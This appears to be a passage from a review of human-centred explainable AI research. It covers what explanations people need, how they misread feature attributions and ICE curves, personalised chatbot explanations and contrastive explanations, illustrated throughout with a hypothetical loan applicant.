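Engineers are more interested in the model itself. The IBM designers said that technical questions about the algorithm came from users with a background in AI, and that seeing how changing an example affects the output would help people debug a model. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) studied 20 users of a bird identification app. Sipos and colleagues report that all of them wanted information that would help them use the app better, but those who cared about the details of the system were mostly technical professionals.

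These needs can conflict, even within one person. The doctors in the IBM study wanted some confirmation of how a system reached its decisions, but they cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. Users' needs also conflict with those of the company that makes the product. Users want to know where the system fails so that they can decide when to rely on it, whereas product teams often hope explanations will persuade more people to use it. Some teams also withheld information to protect proprietary data or avoid legal trouble. A job-seeker who wants to know why an agency introduced an algorithm may run into the same reluctance.

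There is good evidence that questions vary with the person and the task, and that a job title doesn't predict them well. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common each question is. People may also fail to ask about something that matters to them. For example, if Ana doesn't know that a model learns from data on past borrowers, she won't ask who they were. In Schmude and colleagues' study, most questions about data came up only after people had seen the question bank, and several participants said they were missing something but couldn't say what.

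### The trouble with asking

When designers show people a list of explanations and ask which ones they want, people tend to say yes to almost anything, because an extra explanation seems to have no downside (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying Explanation Needs*). Jakob Droste and colleagues named this the "why-not mentality". But unneeded explanations take effort to read and can be stressful.

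An open question avoids this problem but introduces hypothetical bias. People have to imagine using the system, and they may wrongly guess what would puzzle them.

The choice of method also affects which needs come up. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) compared focus groups, interviews and an online survey about the same personnel-management program at a German IT company. The survey drew 364 distinct needs from 188 people, or about two each. Nine interviewees produced 133, or about 15 each, and 105 of these came up in neither the survey nor the focus group. The interviewees named 96 needs before they saw a list of possible types, and the other 37 afterwards. The list may have reminded them of real problems or encouraged them to think of something for every heading, and these counts don't distinguish between the two.

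In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs*, Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) had thirteen employees of an electricity-grid company read step-by-step descriptions of tasks in two programs, without using the programs, and note wherever they would want an explanation. Of the 153 needs they noted, 105 were for a specialist program that the company had only recently introduced and 48 were for Microsoft Teams, which they used every day. The difference may reflect their familiarity with Teams as much as the software itself. The method is useful for planning because it works before a program exists. But people who are told to look for unclear steps will probably find some, and nobody has checked whether these needs arise when people use the programs.

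Observing what people do is one way to avoid both biases. In an earlier study, Deters and colleagues made explanations available throughout a program and recorded which ones people opened. Opening one takes a little time, so users had a reason to be selective. But with this method, someone has to write every explanation in advance.

In their 2025 study, they looked for signs that a person needs an explanation. They asked 66 people to recall moments when everyday software had confused them, and what they did and felt at the time. The catalogue lists 17 behaviours, eight system events such as crashes, six physical reactions and eight emotions. The most common behaviour was moving back and forth through the program, mentioned 44 times. People described a recognisable behaviour in 82 of 99 cases where they didn't know how to do something, but in only one of 11 cases that involved privacy or security.

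Deters and colleagues say the signs still need testing in practice. Their survey covered only moments of confusion, so it can't show how often people click back and forth for other reasons. A program that offered help every time someone did this might mostly interrupt people who were comparing two pages. The approach also depends on someone using a program. Ana's lender sent her a letter and can't see her rereading it.

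### Liking an answer and understanding it

Designers often ask people whether they like an explanation after building it. In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) built a system that takes a question in ordinary language, chooses a type of explanation, runs a suitable method such as SHAP, and writes up the result. They tried it on a model that predicts diabetes. Twenty students and researchers who work with AI each rated 15 answers and then the system as a whole.

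The study reported 67 percent positive ratings overall, but it counted neutral ratings as positive. Even counted this way, only a third of the ratings for confidence in the system, and a third of those for liking to use it for decisions, were positive. The statement "I want to know more about what the AI did" also scored 93 percent. Chari and colleagues treat this as a good sign, but people might say the same after an explanation that didn't tell them enough. The participants weren't patients or doctors, and the study didn't test what they had understood.

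The written answers scored only 25 percent on an automatic check of whether they were faithful to the results behind them. A participant who saw only the final text would have had trouble noticing the mismatch.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheme that measures four things: how good an explanation is, how satisfied people are with it, how well they understand the system afterwards, and how well they perform with it. Chari and colleagues measured trust, satisfaction and curiosity, so high scores could not show that people understood the model or made better decisions.

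Asking people to rate their own understanding doesn't solve this. After spending half an hour getting answers to their own questions, four of Schmude and colleagues' participants rated their understanding higher than before, six rated it lower, and most of the others gave the same rating. One said the conversation had made them realise that they didn't understand the system. That person may have learned more than someone whose rating stayed high. Nine participants became more confident about their vote, and this didn't seem to depend on whether they felt they understood more.

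Finding out what people ask is therefore only a first step. In a study described by Schmude and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues interviewed customers and experts about an automated financial adviser, used the results to design explanations, and tested these in a large survey. The SHAP explanations neither improved people's understanding nor helped them judge when to trust the advice.

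## Experiments on what readers understand

Researchers usually test whether people understand an explanation by asking them questions that it answers. Someone can get all of these right and still draw false conclusions, because people also use explanations to answer questions outside their scope. Ana might correctly read from her feature attribution that her open loans lowered her score by four points compared with the average applicant, but misjudge what she should do about them. Xuan and colleagues worked out the scope of three common types of explanation and tested whether people notice when a question falls outside it.

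### Answers the explanation didn't contain

The study began with interviews of nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A small neural network scored applicants from 0 to 100 on six facts about their borrowing, and anyone who scored at least 50 got a higher credit limit. An applicant called Alex had scored 31. The participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time, and answered the same four questions about each. None of the three explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions.

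When an explanation contained the answer, the participants generally found it. When it didn't, they rarely noticed. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and used it to produce an answer:

| Explanation | Question it couldn't answer | What participants assumed | Participants (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | An input's share shows what changing it would do | 4 |
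| Feature attribution | What could Alex change to reach 50? | The signs of the shares show which way to change the inputs | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which inputs had the biggest impact? | The inputs in the smallest change matter most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | Did this input help or hurt? | An input that has to go up must have hurt | 4 |
| ICE curves | Which inputs had the biggest impact? | The size or shape of a curve shows importance | 9 |
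| ICE curves | Did this input help or hurt? | The present position on the curve shows it | 6 |
| ICE curves | Does this hold for other applicants? | Everyone has the same curves | 9 |

Ana's figures show how badly these reasonable-sounding assumptions can fail. One participant thought that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Ana's open loans have a share of −4, so by this reasoning she should take out more loans. Earning 8,000 euros would get her approved. Someone who assumes that an input must have hurt her if it has to go up would conclude that her income counted against her, but its share is +2. Her ICE curve is steepest for loans, at four points per loan, but her payment history has the largest negative share.

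Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after a term from software development. A leaky abstraction is a simplification that people can't use properly without knowing some of the details it hides. An ICE curve is easy to read because it hides how a program produced it. The curve is enough to show readers whether a higher income would raise the score, but it is leaky when they ask why the slope isn't a measure of importance, because they can't see that without knowing how the curve was produced.

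The researchers' own marking has a similar problem. All nine participants added up the effects from several ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. The researchers counted this as a correct reading, although such totals are usually wrong for a neural network because its inputs interact.

### Why the right explanation wasn't enough

Xuan and colleagues next put all three explanations on one screen, so that participants had the information to answer every question. Many participants picked the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for everything. One ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, saw that the feature attribution seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that the curves were suitable for ranking. Another couldn't understand the attribution and ignored it.

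Each participant then chose one explanation and asked a chatbot questions. The chatbot identified what they wanted to know and showed them an explanation that could answer their question, but it didn't tell them why the first explanation couldn't. After reading the feature attribution, one participant still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual are the important ones. Another still wanted to rank inputs by ICE curves, because the curves also showed what would happen if Alex's figures changed. A third saw a ranking for all applicants that differed from Alex's and found it "very confusing".

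These people received correct information about the model but still held mistaken beliefs about the explanation they had started with. They would probably misread the next ICE curve in the same way. The study describes individual cases and doesn't count how many of the nine changed their minds, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### Stating the limits

According to research on learning, a text corrects a misconception more reliably if it names the false belief, explains why it is false and offers a true alternative than if it gives only the true account. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator on this principle. Suppose someone looking at ICE curves asks which input mattered most. The chatbot compares the question with a written description of what ICE curves can and can't show. It replies that each curve shows how the prediction changes as one input varies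 and the others stay fixed, so the curves don't measure how much each input contributed. It then shows a feature attribution, keeping the ICE curves on the screen, and explains why the attribution answers the question.

The researchers tested this online with 316 people, most of whom reported little familiarity with AI. Half saw feature attributions and half saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a restricted chatbot, which stated why the explanation couldn't answer a question but didn't provide a different explanation. The third group used the full Navigator.

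Everyone practised on two sample applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones, without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| | Explanation alone | Limits stated | Limits stated and suitable explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, feature attribution | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
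| Unanswerable questions, ICE curves | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Answerable questions, feature attribution | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |

Most questions offered three or four possible answers, so someone choosing at random would have got roughly a quarter of the unanswerable ones right. People who saw only the feature attribution did about that well. People who saw only the ICE curves did worse than chance, which suggests that they thought they could see the answer in the curves.

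People did better on the answerable questions with the chatbots. They would have done worse if the chatbots had just taught them to choose "cannot tell" more often. The full Navigator also raised the score on these questions by 13.4 percentage points when people used ICE curves.

Some of the improvement may be due to the instructions, though. Both chatbot groups read that their goal was to find out what the explanation could and couldn't provide, and saw sample questions about its limits. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chatbot. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable, because both groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. Supplying a suitable explanation added 16 points for feature attributions and 26 for ICE curves. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the second explanation provides a contrast, since someone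 who has seen a ranking of inputs can more easily tell that an ICE curve isn't one.

No group used a chatbot that supplied the suitable explanation without stating the limits of the first one, so the experiment can't show how much stating those limits contributed to the full Navigator's result. The evidence that people need to be told the limits comes mainly from the nine interviews. Even with the full version, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions a few minutes after practising.

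When the restricted chatbot stated the limits, its users rated the feature attribution as less detailed than did people who saw the same chart without the chatbot. The full Navigator removed this effect. A lender that judged its letters by customer satisfaction might therefore prefer to leave the limits out, even though more customers would then misread the letters.

### Easy to read, easy to over-read

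Some of the same researchers had found the problem earlier, in an experiment with 200 people. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) used two models simple enough to guarantee faithful explanations, so any mistake came from how participants read them. It compared four types of explanation: feature importance, a map of which inputs lead to which output, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each type, participants judged a statement that the explanation supported and a statement that it left open.

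Feature importance and the map were the easiest to understand, but people also drew the most unsupported conclusions from them. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanations' limits. Four types of explanation are too few to establish that easier explanations are always riskier, but the results do mean that the lender can't rule out a misreading by asking Ana whether she found the letter clear.

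Professionals make similar mistakes. In their review of earlier work, Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, the software that produces feature attributions and similar charts. They also cite a study by Collaris and colleagues in which data scientists' expectations of feature attributions didn't fit the assumptions behind the methods. This is a serious problem because engineers debugging their own models have been among the main users of these tools. If the lender's developer took Ana's −6 for payment history to mean that payment history is the most important input for everyone, they might spend weeks improving the wrong part of the formula.

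### When people can see the model

Rudin proposes using models that people can follow directly, which would avoid some of these mistakes. If Ana has the formula, she doesn't have to guess what a chart means. But *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that seeing a model's workings can distract people from the case in front of them.

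In four experiments with 3,800 people in all, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. Only some participants also saw the model's formula, a weighted sum like the lender's. The model used either two of the facts or all eight.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at working out what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But they were no more inclined to follow its predictions, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

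The researchers suspected information overload. In their third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This is good evidence for information overload, because the note drew attention to the apartment without changing the formula.

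The loan officer could make the same mistake with Ana's file. Checking that 8 + 12 − 8 equals 12 is easy and feels thorough, but it won't reveal that a clerk entered one of her loans twice. The officer might do better to read the file before looking at the calculation.

When the researchers reanalysed their first two experiments, they found that people who saw the more complex, eight-fact formula had been the worst at predicting what the model would do. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Too much information may also explain the results of two other studies, which Xuan, Small and colleagues summarise. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, people who were shown the workings of a university admissions algorithm scored better on a test of understanding but didn't feel that they understood it better. Bell and colleagues found that people considered a black-box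 model just as explainable as a linear regression or a decision tree. The apartment experiments varied the number of inputs the model used, not the length of a text, so they don't show how long a letter to Ana should be.

### Knowing what the inputs mean

Most explanations of this kind refer to the model's inputs, so a reader who doesn't know what an input means can't learn much from them. If a lender says it refused an applicant because of low "income" and "character", "income" is clear but "character" is vague. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to find unclear inputs before anyone builds a model.

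The questionnaire has an eight-statement version for numerical inputs and a nine-statement version for categorical ones. It covers whether people think they know what an input means, how it is measured and why a model would use it. The researchers refined the statements with experts, lay focus groups and a pilot study of 89 people, then collected answers from 1,440 participants to check that the statements belong together statistically. A lender could give the questionnaire to a sample of applicants and use the average scores to favor the inputs they find easiest to understand.

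The scale measures how well people *think* they understand an input. Suppose nearly all of the lender's applicants say that "open loans" is clear, but half of them assume that an overdraft doesn't count. The input would get a high score, but a letter like Ana's would mislead half of them. This could easily happen, since people tend to be overconfident when they misread explanations. The lender could catch the problem by giving applicants a list of debts and asking which ones count as open loans.

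### The same charts for novices and experts

Experts may need different explanations from novices. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave the same three charts to ten novices and ten experts in machine learning, in a program for building models without code. The first chart showed how the average prediction changes with one input. The second ranked the inputs by how much accuracy the model lost when the program shuffled their values. The third was a SHAP attribution for a single case.

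The tasks included producing and interpreting the charts, and at least 80 percent of the participants completed each one. The novices rated the explanations higher, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). The experts were more likely to find them incomplete.

The charts may have suited novices and been too shallow for experts, or the experts may have known enough to notice what was missing. The experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues makes the second reading plausible, because the people who recognised an explanation's limits were less confident. Deciding between the two readings would require questions that can't be answered from the charts, and the chart study included none.

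### Rewriting the text

Language models have made it easy to write a different text for each reader. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with an assistant that answers questions about a business software product. They instructed it to give novices plain explanations with examples and step-by-step directions, experts short answers with more technical terms, and intermediate users something in between. Participants answered two sets of eight exam questions, one with the adapted assistant and one with the ordinary one, and had ten minutes for each set.

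Thirteen people's results counted. On the questions where they had consulted the assistant, the average score changed as follows:

| Group | Ordinary answers | Adapted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| 4 intermediate users | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| 4 experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |

Each set had at most eight questions, so each of these changes amounts to less than one question per person and may be due to chance. Participants rated the adapted answers as more helpful but slightly harder to understand (3.46 out of 5, down from 3.61). The researchers attributed the lower rating to the longer answers for novices, which took time to read under a time limit. They later showed four of the novices pairs of answers to their own questions, without a time limit, and the novices found the adapted answer easier to understand in 86 percent of the comparisons. Whether an explanation suits a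 reader may therefore depend on how much time they have to read it.

*ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) had a larger sample and a clearer result, but that result was for satisfaction. Forty students asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, they reported how much they knew and rated two answers, one of them adapted to their knowledge. The adapted answers averaged 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for the others. In a follow-up with 16 of the students, the program estimated their knowledge from the wording of the question and the rhythm of their typing. Answers based on these estimates scored almost as well as answers based on the students' own reports (3.98 compared with 4.01), while answers without adaptation scored 3.59.

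Users with intermediate knowledge seem to gain least from adapted answers. In the follow-up, adapting to students' reported knowledge raised ratings by about half a point among novices and three-quarters of a point among experts, but hardly at all among self-described intermediates. In Siyan and colleagues' study, intermediate users did slightly worse with adapted answers. Both intermediate groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because an ordinary chatbot answer may already be about right for these users.

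### Texts that nobody recognises

These two studies adapted answers about chemistry or software. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) adapted explanations of work plans that an AI system had produced for teams of robots and people on a building site and a farm. Language models wrote 72 explanations for three kinds of reader: AI experts, finance or administration staff, and non-experts. Five academics with a computer science background then tried to tell which kind of reader each explanation was for.

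The raters identified the intended reader correctly 49.8 percent of the time for the building site and 62.4 percent for the farm, compared with 33 percent for choosing at random among the three readers. They found the texts for non-experts hardest to recognise, with only 36.7 and 23.3 percent correct. One likely reason is that the instructions required every text to explain the "Pareto front", the set of plans whose chance of success can't go up unless their cost does too, and a casual tone doesn't make that idea simple. The results suggest that the texts were only slightly adapted to their readers, but don't show whether non-experts would have understood them, because the raters weren't non-experts themselves.

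In a separate survey, 32 people read a text written for their own group, chose the tone, length and format they preferred, and got a new version. Of the 19 people whose first text about the building site was meant to be highly detailed, 12 thought it was a summary. The 13 non-experts each rated both versions on detail, tone and format. Of their 39 ratings of the new version, 16 were higher than for the first, 13 were lower and 10 were the same. The four finance and management experts lowered more ratings than they raised.

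To adapt Ana's letter, her lender would have to change its content as well as its tone. If the letter only listed SHAP shares in a friendlier tone, she still wouldn't know what would get her the loan.

Experiments like these can show whether people draw correct conclusions from a text they have just read, if the researchers test this and don't only ask for ratings. They can't show what happens when someone uses explanations at work for months. Xuan and colleagues' online study took about 14 minutes on average, and Abarca and colleagues' sessions took about an hour. A loan officer who sees the same kind of chart every day might learn its limits from experience or stop looking at it.

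### Readers who are language models

Adapting a text to its readers requires knowing how much they know, and their questions can be a misleading sign of that. In Siyan and colleagues' study, many novices copied the wording of the exam, so their questions contained more jargon than the experts' did. A program that judged expertise by the questions would have sent these novices the short, technical answers.

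Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, therefore built a chatbot that asks the user one or two questions before it answers. They tested it first on simulated users, which were language models with instructions to behave like someone with a certain level of knowledge. To create a novice, the researchers hid part of a list of the concepts needed to understand the answer. They then repeated the test with people. The table compares the results when GPT-4o ran the chatbot, on two sets of exam questions:

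| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot identified the right level out of five | 77.1% and 87.4% | 68.7% and 76.7% |
| Comprehensibility rating, best earlier method | 3.62 and 3.42 | 3.41 and 3.47 |
| Comprehensibility rating, new chatbot | 3.83 and 3.87 | 4.62 and 4.74 |

The chatbot was worse at judging people than at judging simulated users, but people's ratings of its answers improved far more than simulated users' ratings did. The simulation predicted both outcomes poorly, so it can't replace a test with people.

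The participants were only playing the part of novices or experts. The researchers assigned each person a level of knowledge and gave them a list of the concepts that someone at that level would know. If someone who understands quantum mechanics pretends not to, their rating won't show whether a beginner would have understood the answer.

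## Experiments on contrastive explanations

A program that gives contrastive explanations often has to guess the foil. People make the same guess whenever someone asks them why something happened, and *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested how they do it.

### How people guess the foil

They wrote 15 short stories, three versions each of five situations. In one version, Frank wants cooler air. Turning on the air conditioning would help, but opening the window wouldn't. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. About 50 people read the stories and chose, from three alternatives, what the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 chose from matching alternatives but answered a different question:

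- What could happen next? (This group didn't know the outcome.)
- What is closest to what happened?
- What could have happened instead?

The share of people who chose an alternative as the foil correlated most strongly with the share who thought it could have happened instead (0.82). The correlation was 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

Besch and Gerstenberg think this is because the outcome changes which alternatives seem relevant. Before Sally does anything, a reader might expect Frank to act, since he wants cooler air. Once Sally has opened the window, the obvious alternative is turning on the air conditioning instead. Something similar could happen to Ana at the second lender. Before the decision, she may mainly wonder whether she will get a loan at all. Once the lender offers her a small loan, her "why?" may well mean "why not the full loan?"

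Some of the high correlation may come from the similarity of the two questions, though, because asking "What could have happened instead?" is almost asking participants to name a foil. The participants also chose from ready-made alternatives and assumed that the questioner knew as much as they did, whereas a lender and an applicant rarely know the same things.

The researchers gave the same tasks to four language models, asking each question 50 times per story. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, and GPT-5.2's in 10. The much smaller Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B matched in six and five, and random guessing would match in about five. No model's answers to the other three questions predicted its choice of foil better than assuming all the alternatives were equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may have to tell a chatbot which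 foil they mean.

A program can also cover every possible foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation contains six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, only two reasons remain: it has a card, and it prefers to use its own. If the questioner gives no foil, the program includes every reason that matters for at least one possible foil. The answer is then likely to contain what the person wanted, but it loses some of the brevity that makes contrastive explanations attractive.

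### Predicting the foil from other people's answers

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) predicted the foil from the mistakes people tend to make. Participants had to choose which of seven exercises was best for a fictional person.

To set a standard for the right answer, the researchers had an expert in human movement rank exercises for 12 invented people, then fitted a formula to the rankings. The formula scores each exercise by how well it matches a person's fitness, goals and preferences. They then fitted a second formula, with the same features but different weights, to 100 choices made by 20 laypeople. The predicted foil is the exercise that scores highest on the laypeople's formula, other than the one the AI recommends.

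The program decides what the explanation should mention by scoring the recommended exercise and the foil with the expert's weights and subtracting one from the other, feature by feature. Features on which the two are equal are left out, as Ana's income was when she got a small loan rather than a full one. GPT-4 then turns the remaining differences into sentences.

One of the invented people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. The unilateral explanation gives three reasons: pilates is gentle enough for her, it serves her goals, and she can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation comes with a note that many people would choose resistance training. It gives one reason for choosing pilates, that it does more for flexibility, even though resistance training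 may build more muscle.

The analysis covered 628 US adults in five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer in ten of the 14 tasks. One group had no AI and one got unilateral explanations. The other three got contrastive explanations with different foils: the predicted one, a random one, or the participant's own answer, which they had to give before seeing the AI's.

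| Group | Share correct on the last five tasks | Share of wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |

People who saw predicted foils did significantly better on their own afterwards than people who saw unilateral explanations. The difference was 0.08, or less than half a task out of five, but it came from changing only the content of the explanation. In earlier studies cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people learned from explanations without a recommendation, but not from the usual combination of the two.

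The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20 percent if they had received AI help, but they don't mention doing so for the group without it. This could have made the benefit of AI help look larger than it was. It doesn't affect the comparisons between kinds of explanation.

It is less clear that predicting the foil helped. The predicted foil beat the random one by 0.06, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suits the person in some way, so the random foils were fairly sensible. The predicted foils were also imperfect, because one formula generated them for everyone and laypeople's choices varied a lot. A formula fitted to each person's answers might do better.

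### No better decisions with the AI's help

The contrastive explanations didn't improve decisions while people had the AI's help. Participants with predicted foils chose correctly 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those with unilateral explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overreliance didn't fall either. On the four tasks where the AI was wrong, people with AI help were right 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people without it.

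The design made these errors hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it suggest the wrong answer that laypeople were most likely to give, and the predicted foil was the next most likely wrong answer. Participants were therefore comparing two wrong answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed the AI's mistakes if the foil had been correct.

Participants whose own answers were used as the foil felt less competent and less free in their choices than those who saw the predicted foil. They also followed wrong advice just as often, although earlier studies had found that people rely less on bad advice if they have already given an answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at someone's own choice is more persuasive. If so, this kind of explanation could lead people to abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones.

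Contrastive explanations may also suit some people better than others. Among participants who saw predicted foils, those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52 percent of the final tasks right, and those who scored low got 42 percent. With unilateral explanations, the two groups did almost equally well (40 and 38 percent).

### Do people prefer a contrast?

In *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) found that people generally do. In their first experiment, 83 participants imagined that they ran a childcare centre or worked in sales for a phone company, and read pairs of explanations for an AI's predictions. The basic version stated the rule the AI had applied. The contrastive version added an expectation the reader might have had and explained why it was wrong. For example,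 children who already have good childcare usually go on the waiting list, so a reader might be surprised when one gets a priority place. The contrastive version explained that nearly all such children get priority if their health is average and their parents' jobs make childcare difficult.

Participants preferred the contrastive version in 112 of 205 comparisons about childcare and the basic version in 45. In 252 comparisons about the phone company, they preferred the contrastive version in 117 and the basic version in 78. In the rest, they liked both or neither. The phone company participants preferred the contrastive version only when the prediction differed from what they had expected. The childcare participants preferred it either way, but when they had guessed the outcome, they thought it contained more irrelevant or misleading material than the basic version. This fits Miller's view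 that people ask why when something surprises them.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result. Each of 698 participants read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a heart diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. One, the complete explanation, gave all the causes without comparing the person with anyone. The others included a counterfactual, a comparison with someone who had got the opposite outcome, and a comparison with the person's own past. Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest, both for general preference and for how understandable, useful and trustworthy they found it.

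The refused loan was an exception, as participants there liked the counterfactual and the comparison with an approved customer best. In a scenario about a driver who was running late, a comparison with the usual journey ("there was heavy snow last night") did about as well as the complete explanation. Of the 77 participants who mentioned comparisons in their comments, 13 didn't want any, and another 14 didn't want to be compared with other people. One reason they gave was that everyone's circumstances are different. Comparing Ana with Bo might therefore annoy her even if it explained the decision well.

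The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Both asked people which of several texts they liked, and people tend to welcome extra information when it seems to have no downside. Maruf and colleagues' contrastive version contained the basic one and was about twice as long (60 words compared with 29). In Ahn and colleagues' study, the complete explanation contained the most information. People in both studies may simply have preferred to be told more. But that doesn't explain all the results, since the refused-loan group liked two of the shorter explanations best. One of Maruf and colleagues' longer contrastive texts also did no better than the basic version (22 preferences to 26). It explained why a fact about the person had made no difference to a prediction that was already likely.

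Winikoff's contrastive explanations were shorter than the full ones, and readers' preferences were mixed. The 104 people in the analysis read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations, preferred the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the foil was throwing the pancake to flip it. Because of this foil, the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that the contrast did badly because readers hadn't thought of throwing the pancake. They may have been wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment.

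Participants, who had received full, contrastive or no explanations, also rated the systems. The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 against 3.0 for one system and 3.67 against 3.17 for the other. However, the contrastive group thought they understood the system better than the full-explanation group did in only one of the six situations. Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read no explanation. The contrastive group may therefore have reported more trust mainly because their explanations lacked whatever put people off the full ones.

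### What a fixed contrast can hide

A contrast directs attention to one kind of difference, and people may overlook others. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2020) gives the example of Alex, who ate the cake. If the question is why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate it, people look for differences between Alex and the others, not between the cake and the other food.

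In one experiment, 340 adults tried to find patterns that predicted an outcome. Some patterns concerned who was acting and others what they acted on, so the best predictions required both kinds. Participants who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering the other patterns.

This could affect the developer at Ana's lender. Suppose that borrowers with short payment records default more often, and that long loans also go unpaid more often, regardless of the borrower. If the developer only asks why one borrower defaulted rather than another, they may discover the effect of payment records but miss the effect of loan length. A narrow contrast is less of a problem for Ana, because she wants to understand one decision about herself and isn't looking for patterns.

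Buçinca and colleagues found no sign of this drawback, since people who saw contrastive explanations did better on new tasks afterwards. But their foil changed from task to task, so the explanation might cover goals for one person and fitness for the next. A tool that compared every applicant with the average approved applicant would be more likely to have this drawback.

### Why contrast might help people learn

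In the Natalie example, the contrastive and unilateral explanations are both about 70 words long, although contrastive explanations are often said to help because they are shorter. The contrastive one gives fewer reasons and says more about the one that matters. Giving fewer reasons does not seem to be enough on its own. Explanations with random foils also left out shared features, but people who saw them scored only 0.02 higher than people who saw unilateral explanations.

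Having two options to compare might also make people think harder, but a second option on its own did little for learning. It did affect choices. Participants who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to pick the foil if they had seen it, and random foils attracted about as many of these choices as predicted ones. Both kinds of foil also made people feel freer in their decisions than unilateral explanations did, so the feeling of having a choice seems to come from seeing a second option.

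The remaining explanation is that the predicted foil matched what the person was thinking. The group with predicted foils scored highest, and the note about what "many people" would choose can't explain its lead, because the random foils came with the same note. But a person's own answer should be the best match, and the group whose foils were their own answers scored 0.43, slightly below the group with predicted foils. This difference may be due to chance, or it could have arisen because participants who already agreed with the AI got a unilateral explanation, or because being corrected put people off. A matched foil is the most plausible of the three explanations for the predicted foils' lead, but the evidence for it is a marginally significant difference in one experiment.

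A better test would vary these features separately. It would keep all the texts the same length and predict each person's foil from their own earlier answers, so that nobody had to commit to an answer first. The table uses Natalie's case to show which groups should learn more under each account:

| What people read | Fewer reasons help | A second option helps | A matched foil helps |
|---|---|---|---|
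| All three reasons for pilates | no | no | no |
| Only the reason about flexibility, with no other exercise mentioned | yes | no | no |
| All three reasons, with a random exercise listed as another option | no | yes | no |
| A comparison of pilates with a random exercise | yes | yes | no |
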